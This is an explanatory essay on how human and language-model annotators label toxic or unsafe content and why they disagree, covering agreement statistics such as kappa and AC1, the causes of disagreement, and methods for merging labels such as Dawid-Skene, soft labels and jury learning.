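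The crowd was not necessarily careless. The experts also write the guidelines for Google's raters, so they have authority over what the company's policy means. If "unsafe" means "against the policy", their label is the better one. If it means that users would consider the reply harmful, the 104 raters are better evidence, though still not a representative sample of users. If the chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, the forum or company needs a pharmacist, because neither familiarity with the policy nor a majority vote can settle whether the dose is dangerous.

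### What people are in a position to notice

Standpoint theory, developed by feminist philosophers such as Sandra Harding, gives a reason to look beyond recognised experts. People harmed by a social arrangement have to deal with its effects, while those who benefit can often ignore them, so the people it harms will tend to notice things that others miss. Harding also called for "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine their own social position and assumptions as critically as their evidence. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026) draws on this idea to argue against objectivity as an ideal for value-laden labels, although Harding meant it as a stricter standard of objectivity rather than a rejection of it.

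The lynching conversation fits the argument, because a rater whose family remembers such violence will probably see at once what is wrong with a cheerful reply. The posts in African American English fit it less well, since Black and White annotators in the study of 641 workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. Social position seems to make an insight more likely but does not guarantee it.

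Even if the argument is sound, it does not determine whose label should count. Three in ten Black raters did not call the chatbot's reply unsafe, so Black raters had no shared verdict for Google to adopt. Some comments set disadvantaged groups against each other, as when a gay man mocks a religious minority that condemns homosexuality. Recognizing that a joke relies on an old stereotype also doesn't settle whether the forum should delete it. Sap and colleagues recommend publishing annotators' attitudes along with the labels, and leave open whose perspective a toxicity filter should adopt. A standpoint theorist can accept all this and still insist that the panel include people from the group a comment mocks. How much weight to give their answers is a question about merging labels.

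Arzberger's team asked thirty crowd workers to describe their own standpoint as annotators. The workers listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the relevant parts of their identity and explained why.

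Some of the answers were informative. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair" and then realised that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilinguals. Another tagged her gender when discussing the job and her ethnicity when discussing the beauty product, a shift that a fixed demographic record would not capture. But one man's whole explanation was "Women", and some participants found it painful to revisit their experiences. The task took an average of 32 minutes for two texts.

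The study had no control group, so it can't show that reflection changes labels. It also can't show that the identities people named influenced their ratings, because the researchers asked about identity before anyone read the texts. The written reasons may be more useful than the tags, because anyone can check whether requiring native speakers excludes fluent bilinguals, no matter who pointed it out.

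### Annotators' freedom to decide

Annotators often have little time to reflect and little say in what the labels mean. According to Smart and colleagues, much of this work is insecure piecework in low-income countries, sometimes under close surveillance. They say that most annotators live in the Global South, but that reliable figures are scarce because companies keep them private. Citing Miceli and colleagues, they describe a prevailing assumption that whoever pays for the project may dictate what the labels mean, and they add that workers seldom have a way to question them. For example, a worker in India might have to sort photographs of people into American racial categories that make little sense where she lives.

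If the client dictates what each label means, hiring a more diverse workforce will change the labeling very little. This is appropriate for a forum that wants labels for rule 4, since the annotators' job is to apply the forum's rule. It becomes a problem if the forum presents the labels as the annotators' own opinions, or if an annotator sees that a category doesn't fit and has nobody to tell. Pay can also distort the answers. Arzberger's team notes that crowdsourcing platforms reward speed and consensus. Workers who expect to lose money for unusual answers have a reason to guess what the others will say, so agreement among them is poor evidence that they share a view.

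### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now use language models to label data. A model has no social position of its own, but its labels match some people's better than others'. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, tested 11 models in August 2024 on 400 rules of thumb about how to behave. For each rule, the model chose one of five ranges to estimate how many people would agree. The team counted the steps, from 0 to 4, between the model's choice and the most common choice among American annotators, 50 of whom had judged each rule.

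Nine of the models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. The team also concludes that the models favour people with higher incomes, but this is less clear. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three, including GPT-4o, to those earning under $30,000. Each rule had only 50 answers to divide among the groups, so the most common answer in a small group could easily be due to chance.

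Which model came closer to the human answer depended on the format of the prompt. When the prompt listed only the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B was 0.8 steps from the human answer on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.8 steps away. When it also described the options in plain text, Llama's distance rose to 2.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell to 1.1.

Estimates from newer models can still misrepresent what people think. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how different age groups would rate the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. For politeness, the model's estimates of the groups' average ratings were off by about 7.5 percentage points. For offensiveness, they were off by 14 points when the prompt included a few examples of human ratings and by more than 19 when it did not.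 The offensiveness estimates for people aged 50 and over were off by more than 24 points with every prompt.

Telling the model to answer as a member of the group did not solve the problem. With such a persona, GPT-5.2's error for the over-50s was 28 points. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found that personas often failed to improve models' labels for sexist tweets and sometimes made them worse. This is unsurprising when the aim is to predict individuals, because demographic details are weak predictors of how a particular person will label. But Mehrotra's team was estimating group averages, so the ecological fallacy doesn't explain GPT-5.2's errors.

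A small sample of human labels can correct a model's estimate, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Let $m_i$ be the model's label for comment *i* and $h_i$ the label from a person in the group of interest. The model labels all *n* comments, and people label a random sample *S* of *k* of them. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} (h_i - m_i)$$

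Suppose the model marks 30% of 10,000 comments as offensive. In a random sample of 200, it marks 31%, while people over 50 mark 20%. The model's rate on the sample is 11 points higher than theirs, so the corrected estimate of the share they would mark among all the comments is 19%.

In Mehrotra's offensiveness task, this kind of correction reduced the average error to 3.9 points, and to 5.6 for the over-50s. The team's own variant, which collects more human ratings from the groups the model seems to misjudge, did slightly better for the over-50s (5.2) but worse on average (6.0). Both methods need ratings from people in the group concerned. If the forum corrected its model with students' ratings, it would get a good estimate only of what students find offensive.

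## Finding out why annotators disagree

When one person labels a comment "toxic" and another labels it "not toxic", one of them may have clicked the wrong button or missed a joke. Or both may have understood the comment, and one of them thought the insult was deserved. The recorded labels are the same in every case. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) say in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation teams often use agreement as their main sign of quality. They object that annotators may agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way.

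### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 comments.

| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Ana: not toxic | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 comments, but most of the comments are harmless, and two people who almost always answered "not toxic" without reading anything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Ana and Ben each called 10% of the comments toxic. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "toxic" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of comments and "not toxic" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

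$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Ana and Ben therefore achieved 44% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa uses the same scale, on which a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If Ana and Ben had both called 45 comments toxic and 45 harmless, with their 10 disagreements again split evenly, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. In an extreme case from *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell into one category.

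Gwet's AC1, a rival coefficient, estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$ for two labels, where *q* is the average share of "toxic" answers. For Ana and Ben, this estimate is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. But two people who each labelled a random 10% of the comments "toxic" would still score about 0.78. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out this weakness and denies that any coefficient recovers the one correct amount of reliability. Kappa and AC1 can also move in opposite directions. In a comparison of four AI systems in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), changing the rule for which documents counted raised kappa for all six pairs and lowered AC1 for all six.

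Reporting agreement on each label separately is more informative. Ana and Ben gave 20 "toxic" labels between them, and for 10 of those the other annotator also chose "toxic", so their agreement on "toxic" is 50%, compared with 94% on "not toxic".

A low kappa means that Ana's labels are a poor substitute for Ben's, which matters if the forum expects both to apply the same rule. It doesn't show why they disagree. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) says the cause could be noise, a vague construct or differences between the raters. The labels may still be useful for other purposes, such as finding examples to discuss in staff training.

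A high value also doesn't show that the labels are correct. The four AI systems were checking whether each company filing stated a certain threshold, which is a factual question. When all four answered "no", a statistical model fitted to their answers estimated the chance of a threshold at less than 1 in 10,000. But if all four make the same mistake, no analysis of their answers alone can reveal it, because the answers look the same as they would if they were correct.

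### Five causes and how to separate them

| Cause | Example at the forum | What would bring the answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ben means to click "not toxic" and clicks "toxic" | Asking him again |
| Unclear instructions | Nobody has told annotators whether quoting an insult counts as making one | A clearer rule |
| Ambiguous comment | "Great work, as always" could be praise or sarcasm | Agreeing on which reading to label |
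| Missing information | Annotators can't tell whether the author of a joke belongs to the group it mocks | The missing fact |
| Difference in values | Ana and Ben both see that a comment mocks a group, but only Ana objects | Possibly nothing |

A difference in values leaves no mark of its own on a label, so the forum has to find it by ruling out the other causes:

1. Compare how often each annotator uses each label. A large gap suggests that people are applying different thresholds.
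2. Mix some old comments into a later batch. If annotators often contradict their earlier answers, much of the disagreement may be slips.
3. Ask for a short reason wherever annotators split. If the reasons rely on different interpretations of a rule, rewrite the rule and have people label the comments again.
4. Show the annotators the rest of the discussion, and ask what each of them takes the comment to mean.
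5. Ask a descriptive question, such as whether the comment makes fun of people for belonging to a group. Annotators who agree on this and on the meaning, but still disagree about whether the comment is acceptable, probably differ in their values.

Step 1 takes little effort and can show where disagreement comes from. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement about whether posts were stigmatising fell from 62% to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The comparison traced the drop to the newcomer, but it could not show whether the newcomer had misunderstood the guidelines or took a stricter view of stigma.

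Researchers have divided the causes in other ways. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) attributes disagreement to the annotator, the data or the context. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) group the causes under data, task and annotator. They also separate systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. Harvey and colleagues list error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity, and stress that problems that look alike in the labels often need different remedies.

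Annotator identity shows who disagrees but not why, so it does not really belong in a list of causes. For example, Black and White raters differed over the chatbot's cheerful reply about a lynching tree. The White raters who called it safe may have missed the reference, or they may have recognised it and not minded. A footnote about lynching would help only if they had missed the reference.

### Asking the same person twice

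Asking people the same question again after a delay measures what Klaus Krippendorff called stability. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) explains how he distinguished it from reproducibility, which is agreement between people, and accuracy, which is agreement with a standard. The paper also warns that repeating questions is expensive and that tired annotators become careless.

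Asking annotators the same questions twice shows how much disagreement to expect from slips alone. If two people have identical opinions and slip at random, equally often, they will disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answers. If Ana and Ben each change their answer on 8 of the 100 comments when asked again, slips could account for about 8 of their 10 disagreements.

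Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and others in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were more consistent. They scored pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and when they saw a pair again after a long delay, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Yet different raters' scores for meaning correlated at only 0.45, which suggests that the raters differed from one another in stable ways.

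Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeated answers to correct the test scores of models. They want to compare a model with each annotator's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked many times with no memory of earlier answers. Let *p* be the probability that a recorded answer differs from the primary label. Two answers to a yes-or-no question contradict each other when exactly one of them is off, so the rate of self-contradiction *r* is

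$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

They applied this to 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had collected, with about 100,000 repeated answers. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 17.6%. Take a comment with six votes for "toxic" and four against. If *t* is the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic", then

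$$0.60 = t(1-p) + (1-t)p$$

and *t* is about 0.65. The slips had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was. (The paper's own worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% not toxic, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The table compares a real toxicity model with an imaginary one that always predicts the majority label. ROC AUC is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags.

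| Measure | Real model, tested on majority labels | Real model, tested on primary labels | Perfect majority predictor, tested on primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

The real model's ROC AUC was already close to the highest that a model could achieve by predicting the majority's view. The perfect predictor's recall was only 0.494, so about half of all the stable "toxic" opinions concerned comments that most annotators considered acceptable. Better predictions of the majority's view would not satisfy the people who held those opinions.

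In other tasks, the perfect majority predictor agreed with roughly 62.6% of primary labels on whether news articles were credible, 79.5% on adult content, 91.1% on objects in photographs and 99.7% on which sense of a word a sentence used. These are rough estimates. Gordon's team checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. The method closed only about a quarter of the gap between accuracy measured with ordinary labels and accuracy measured with those annotators' usual answers, and about a third of the gap in ROC AUC. Some of the disagreement left after the correction is therefore probably noise.

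Repeating the question also can't catch a mistake that an annotator makes consistently. An annotator who never notices sarcasm will give the same wrong answer every time, and the method will count it as an opinion. Someone who changes their answer may not have made a mistake, either. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a fact-checker who is torn about an article might accept either label.

If annotators weren't asked any question twice, a team can look for votes that are unusual for the person who cast them. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which deals with arguments that leave a premise unstated, treats such votes as the most likely inconsistencies. But when an annotator who rarely calls anything toxic flags a comment, the annotator may have made a mistake or the comment may be exceptionally nasty.

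### Asking for reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotators' mistakes from human label variation, meaning differences between labels that don't come from mistakes. They chose natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a passage (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). People usually think of this task as a matter of understanding and logic, not taste.

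Four trained annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, each read all 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it to that item still stood by their reason.

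According to one passage, the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Four annotators had to decide whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One answered "entailment", with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four later rejected this, including the person who gave it. Two answered "neutral" because the passage gives only a lower limit, and all four accepted that. The fourth answered "contradiction" because the passage mentions cents rather than dollars. This annotator later rejected that reason, but two of the other three accepted it.

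By the researchers' rule, 129 of the 878 different labels given to items (14.7%) were errors. After they removed these, items still had an average of 1.5 labels each. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only the labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted, but part of that rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels removes a main source of disagreement.

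These percentages do not carry over to ordinary datasets, because the team drew its items from a collection chosen for low agreement. The annotators also saw one another's reasons before reconsidering their own, so some may have been persuaded or deferred to the others. The annotator who chose "contradiction" evidently had a change of mind rather than clicking the wrong button.

The second round of judgements revealed mistakes that a count of votes would miss. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from most to least suspicious in several ways and counted the errors in the top 100. A random ranking would have found about 15. Ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen a label found 35, since an unpopular label is often a legitimate reading. Ranking by how few approvals a label's reasons received from the other three annotators found 47.

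Annotators' reasons can also reveal disagreement when their labels match. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, people gave the same label but understood the text differently.

### How much of the variation is error?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data with a statistical model of four sources of variation: how hard an item is, each annotator's lasting tendencies, momentary lapses, and how well particular pairs of annotators understand each other. The apparent source of the errors depended on how they defined an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only cases where annotators later rejected their own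 labels, the variation was almost entirely between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items).

Chew and colleagues conclude that several individual truths describe the task better than one shared truth, but their own test supports this only weakly. They predict that, if each person has their own truth, acceptance of a reason will depend much more on who wrote it, and on the pairing of writer and judge, than on the item. The variance was 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairings and 0.94 for items. Only the judges' general strictness varied more (1.16), and there were just four judges. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two annotators may keep agreeing because they use the same shortcut, so a stable pattern does not prove that there are several truths.

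Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, examined another task that seems to have little to do with values. Annotators read two neighbouring sentences and chose a connecting word, such as "because", to show how the sentences were related. The researchers then judged the reason for each of 300 labels, from three people on 100 items.

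| Judgement | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Matches at least one other annotator | 35% |
| The text is ambiguous | 31% |
| The text is hard to process (complex sentences or subtle cues) | 15% |
| Annotation error | 11% |
| Task design, such as a correct connecting word that sounds unnatural | 8% |

About half of the labels that matched nobody else's came from ambiguity, and one in six were errors. In one ambiguous passage, a man lowers a window, and the next sentence describes heavy rain and then his annoyance at having no umbrella. One annotator thought the link between the sentences was that he opened the window despite the rain, and another thought it was that the two events happened at the same time.

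The estimate depends on the researchers' ability to reconstruct what annotators were thinking. The researchers counted a label as an error if they couldn't justify it, so a careless guess that happened to fit the text was recorded as ambiguity. Some annotators also seem to have chosen "no direct relation" whenever a passage was difficult. Those labels look like interpretations in the data, but the annotators may have given up. Yung and colleagues accept that ambiguity can make errors hard to distinguish from interpretations.

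Annotators disagree somewhat even when the standard is clear. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026), four students scored answers that people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about COVID-19, using official health guidance as the standard. Their agreement on the seven main questions, measured by a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, ranged from 0.42 to 0.70. Differences between questions accounted for 34% of the variation in scores and differences between annotators for 1%. Kellert and colleagues infer that disagreement comes mainly from the difficulty of the questions.

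Their figures don't support this, because they divide up variation in the scores, not disagreement about them. Even if the four students had agreed on every answer, difficult questions would still have received lower scores, so the question would still have explained a large share of the variation. The 1% does show that no student was much stricter than the others overall. The students' disagreements about particular answers are part of the remaining 65%, along with differences in what the respondents knew.

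### Disagreement is not a test for value judgements

Annotators can agree or disagree on both factual labels and value judgements, so the forum can't assume that unanimous labels are factual and contested ones are value judgements. Khurana and colleagues come close to this assumption. They call an input "monophonic" when annotators are unanimous, associate such inputs with factuality, and say that a model can then predict the ground truth directly.

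| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The label contains no value judgement | "7", for a clearly written numeral | "Relief", for what the writer of a short message felt |
| The label contains a value judgement | "Cruel", for a comment taunting a grieving parent | "Rude", for a sarcastic remark about religion |

Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a Reddit comment that reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people labelled its emotion, and each gave a different answer. But what the writer felt is a matter of fact, and the writer could probably have told them. The annotators disagreed because they lacked information, so disagreement alone does not show that a label involves a value judgement.

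Annotators can also be making a value judgement when they all agree. If the forum's first panel all came from one strict village, they might unanimously label a wife's joke about her husband "disrespectful", while a second panel, from a city, split down the middle. Both panels would be answering the same question and judging how spouses ought to treat each other. In language inference too, unanimity can depend on who answers. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* included 12 items whose original annotators had been unanimous, and new annotators often disagreed about them.

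Disagreement can still be evidence of a value judgement. If Ana and Ben agree about what a comment means, who wrote it and what harm it is likely to do, but disagree about whether it is acceptable, the best remaining explanation is that their values differ. A low kappa alone is not enough, because it doesn't rule out the other causes of disagreement.

### Can both sides be right?

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct. Philosophers use the term *faultless disagreement* for cases in which people seem to disagree but neither is mistaken. For example, if Ana thinks a joke is funny and Ben thinks it isn't, they appear to contradict each other, yet it seems wrong to say that one of them has made an error.

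A short argument suggests that Ana and Ben can't disagree about whether a joke is funny without one of them being wrong. Either the joke is funny or it isn't. If it is, Ben believes something false, and if it isn't, Ana does. One reply is that Ana means "funny to me" and Ben means "not funny to me". Both are then right, but they no longer disagree, any more than two people who give their own different birthdays. Relativists hold instead that Ana and Ben are talking about the same claim, which is true relative to her sense of humour and false relative to his. Relativists must then explain why Ana and Ben have any reason to argue.

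Whether Ana and Ben can both be right depends partly on what the forum asked them. If it asked whether they personally find the comment offensive, Ana's "yes" and Ben's "no" can both be true. If it asked whether the comment is degrading, the question is about the comment itself, and someone who believes in objective moral truths will say that one of them is wrong, however careful and sincere both have been. Slave owners and abolitionists held stable opinions and could give reasons for them, but hardly anyone now thinks that both sides were right.

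Asking annotators again and having them exchange reasons therefore can't establish that a disagreement is faultless. It can show that Ana and Ben each mean what they said, and that other people can understand their reasons. This may be enough to justify keeping both labels in the dataset, even for someone who is sure that one of them is false, because the data don't show which one.

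## Combining several labels into one training signal

Four of the forum's ten annotators called the comment that mocks a social group toxic, and six did not. Most training methods take one label per comment, so somebody has to choose a rule for merging the ten labels. Developers who merge people's comparisons of chatbot answers face the same choice.

### Voting and discussion

A majority vote labels the comment "not toxic". One justification for voting assumes that there is a right answer and that annotators make their mistakes independently. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and larger panels are right more often. But suppose a comment contains a code word few people know, so that each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right. The majority of three is then right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. *Toward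 a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) warns of items so complex that most raters get them wrong and the real experts are a minority.

Voting can also be defended as a fair way to settle a question that has no right answer. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) object that annotators differ in how well informed they are and in how the model's decisions affect them. For example, the six outsiders on the forum's panel lose little if the filter lets the comment through.

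A stricter rule requires at least 12 raters per item and keeps the item only if the majority is statistically significant. With 12 raters, at least ten must choose the same label. The forum would have to discard the mocking comment and all others that divide its users. Its model would be trained only on comments that hardly anybody disputes, but would still have to classify disputed ones once in use.

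Annotators can also talk until they agree. This works if people change their minds for good reasons, as when somebody points out sarcasm the others missed. But people also give in to higher rank or a majority, and Basile and colleagues worry about those who feel intimidated in a group debate. If the four members of the mocked group give in because the outsiders outnumber them, the file will record a unanimous "not toxic", which is more misleading than a vote of six to four.

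### Weighting annotators by accuracy

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true responses from conflicting records. Their model treats the true label as hidden and gives each annotator their own error rates. Its key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that annotators answer independently of one another once the true label is fixed.

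Suppose that toxic and harmless comments are equally common. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time say "not toxic", and one who is right 90% of the time says "toxic". If the comment is toxic, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6. So

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.8$$

and the one reliable annotator outweighs the other two. Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, so the method estimates them from the labels:

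1. Give each comment a provisional probability of being toxic, such as its share of "toxic" votes.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with these probabilities.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probabilities, as in the example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This method is good at finding people who click at random, but it goes wrong when a minority has a steady but different standard. Suppose the forum's ten annotators label 100 comments. They all call 30 of them toxic and 50 harmless. The other 20 mock the group, and the four members always call them toxic while the six outsiders never do. The estimated probability that these 20 are toxic starts at 0.4, falls to about 0.04 after one round, and is practically zero after two. By then the outsiders' estimated accuracy is close to perfect, while the members appear to flag 29% of harmless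 comments by mistake. The method has measured only how often the members depart from the majority. If the panel had six members and four outsiders, the outsiders would appear to miss 40% of toxic comments.

The independence assumption makes the result look more certain than it is. The six outsiders answer alike because they share an outlook, but the calculation multiplies their answers together as six separate pieces of evidence.

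In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another. As the groups disagreed about more items, Dawid–Skene and four other standard methods recovered the majority's view but increasingly misreported the minority's, because a single label cannot match two groups that differ. The team's own model, which gives each group its own true label, produced reliability estimates that correlated at 0.81 with the simulated annotators' actual reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one truth for everybody.

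Estimating a separate truth for each group helps only if the forum has enough labels from the smaller group. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover, with 92% accuracy, the view of a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group that made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item. The original problem also remains within each group, because the model assumes that all attentive members give the same answer. A Black rater who sincerely disagrees with most other Black raters looks like a careless one.

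### What "0.4 toxic" means

A soft label keeps the split. Instead of "not toxic", the comment's label becomes 0.4 toxic and 0.6 not toxic. If the model's output is *q*, a common loss for such labels is

$$-0.4\log q - 0.6\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when *q* is 0.4. Listing the comment ten times in the training data, four times as toxic and six times as not toxic, gives the same average loss.

Soft labels do not require a true answer. They count every annotator equally, so a wrong click changes the share of annotators recorded for each answer as much as a considered opinion does.

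The number 0.4 can mean two things. It may be the chance that the comment is toxic. In that case the comment either is toxic or isn't, we don't know which, and better evidence should move the number towards 0 or 1. Or it may be the share of people who object. Asking a thousand more people would then make the number more precise, but it might well stay at 0.4. Dawid–Skene estimates the chance, while a soft label records the share. A model trained on either returns a number between 0 and 1, so the forum's staff can't tell from the number alone which of the two it is.

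The forum needs to know whether 40% is the chance that a comment breaks a rule or the share of people who object to it, because the two call for different responses. If it is the chance of a violation, the forum can ask a moderator to check. If it is the share of people who object, there may be nothing left to find out, and the forum has to decide how many objections are enough to act on.

The share of people who object also depends on which population is counted. Suppose the mocked group makes up 5% of the forum's users and, as on the panel, all of its members object to the comment and no one else does. Then 5% of users object, not 40%. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint in *Jury Learning* about models that predict "40% of annotators will say this comment is toxic". They argue that someone who has to act on the prediction needs to know who disagrees and why.

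### Modelling annotators one by one or in clusters

A model can keep track of who disagrees by predicting each annotator's answer separately. One shared part of the model processes the comment, and each annotator *j* has their own output $f_j$. Training minimises the total loss over the labels that people actually gave:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} L(y_{ij}, f_j(x_i))$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of people who labelled comment *i*, and $y_{ij}$ is *j*'s label. The method assumes that each person has a fairly consistent standard, and it does not treat anyone's standard as the true one. It works poorly for people who labelled very little. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts in which one of the 11 annotators had labelled 46% of the posts and another had labelled 4%. For datasets with thousands of annotators, Xu and Jurgens describe models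 that represent each person by a short list of learned numbers instead of a separate output.

The forum still has to turn ten predicted answers into one decision, and if it takes a majority vote, it will again label the mocking comment "not toxic".

Belay's team instead calculates the agreement between each pair of annotators, groups those who tend to agree into clusters (usually three), and takes a majority vote within each cluster. A model learns to predict each cluster's label, and a majority of the clusters decides the final answer. This doesn't require knowing anyone's race or age, but each cluster gets one vote whatever its size, so an annotator in a small cluster has more influence than one in a large cluster.

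With three clusters, the label for the mocking comment could depend on how the algorithm groups the ten people, even if their answers about this comment stay the same. If the six outsiders form one cluster and the four members split into two because they disagree about other comments, the result is "toxic". If the members form one cluster and the outsiders split into two, the result is "not toxic".

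### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, the forum has to say openly whose views should decide. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, based on the text, the annotator's background and their past ratings.
2. Choose who should fill the seats of a jury, for example six women and six men, with three of the twelve being Black.
3. Draw annotators at random to fill those seats, predict their ratings and average them. Repeat this with many different juries.
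4. Take the median of the juries' averages as the verdict.

The system also reports how many of the juries would have ruled differently and the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every annotator. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, which fits the evidence that group membership only weakly predicts one person's labels. Among the racial groups, predictions improved most for Black annotators, with the average error falling from 1.12 to 0.65.

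The team also asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of their designs. In the original data, 74% of an average comment's annotators were White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. This is good evidence that a jury's make-up affects its verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better, because the only standard for judging them would be another jury.

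The forum would also have to choose how to combine its jurors' answers. Suppose it gives members of the mocked group four of the twelve seats, and everyone answers as their counterparts on the original panel did. In a majority vote, the members lose eight to four. But they rate the comment's severity at 9.5 out of 10 on average, and the outsiders rate it at 0.3, so the jury's average is 3.4. If the forum deletes anything that averages 3 or more, it would delete the comment. Averaging takes account of how strongly people object, but it also gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates.

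Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury to suit the comment, for example by including more women when it concerns women's issues. This seems reasonable except when a comment sets two disadvantaged groups against each other, because someone then has to decide who the victim is before choosing the jury. Unlike a courtroom jury, this one does not deliberate. The outcome depends on votes that a model predicts for people who never see the comment.

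### Perspectivism and its critics

Perspectivism is the view that annotators' separate labels should be kept and used. Basile and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which keeps all the labels throughout training and testing, from a weak version, which calls for several opinions on each item but allows them to be reduced to one label. The weak version is broad enough to include expert meetings that end in consensus and even majority votes, although Basile and colleagues aim to replace datasets built on majority labels. The boundary between the versions is also unclear. They recommend listing an item once for each label as the easiest form of strong perspectivism, but their table of methods classes the same technique as weak.

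The best argument for keeping the original labels is that merging them can't be undone. The forum can use the ten original answers to calculate every result described so far, and can change its mind next year about which to use, but it can't recover those answers if it kept only the merged label "not toxic".

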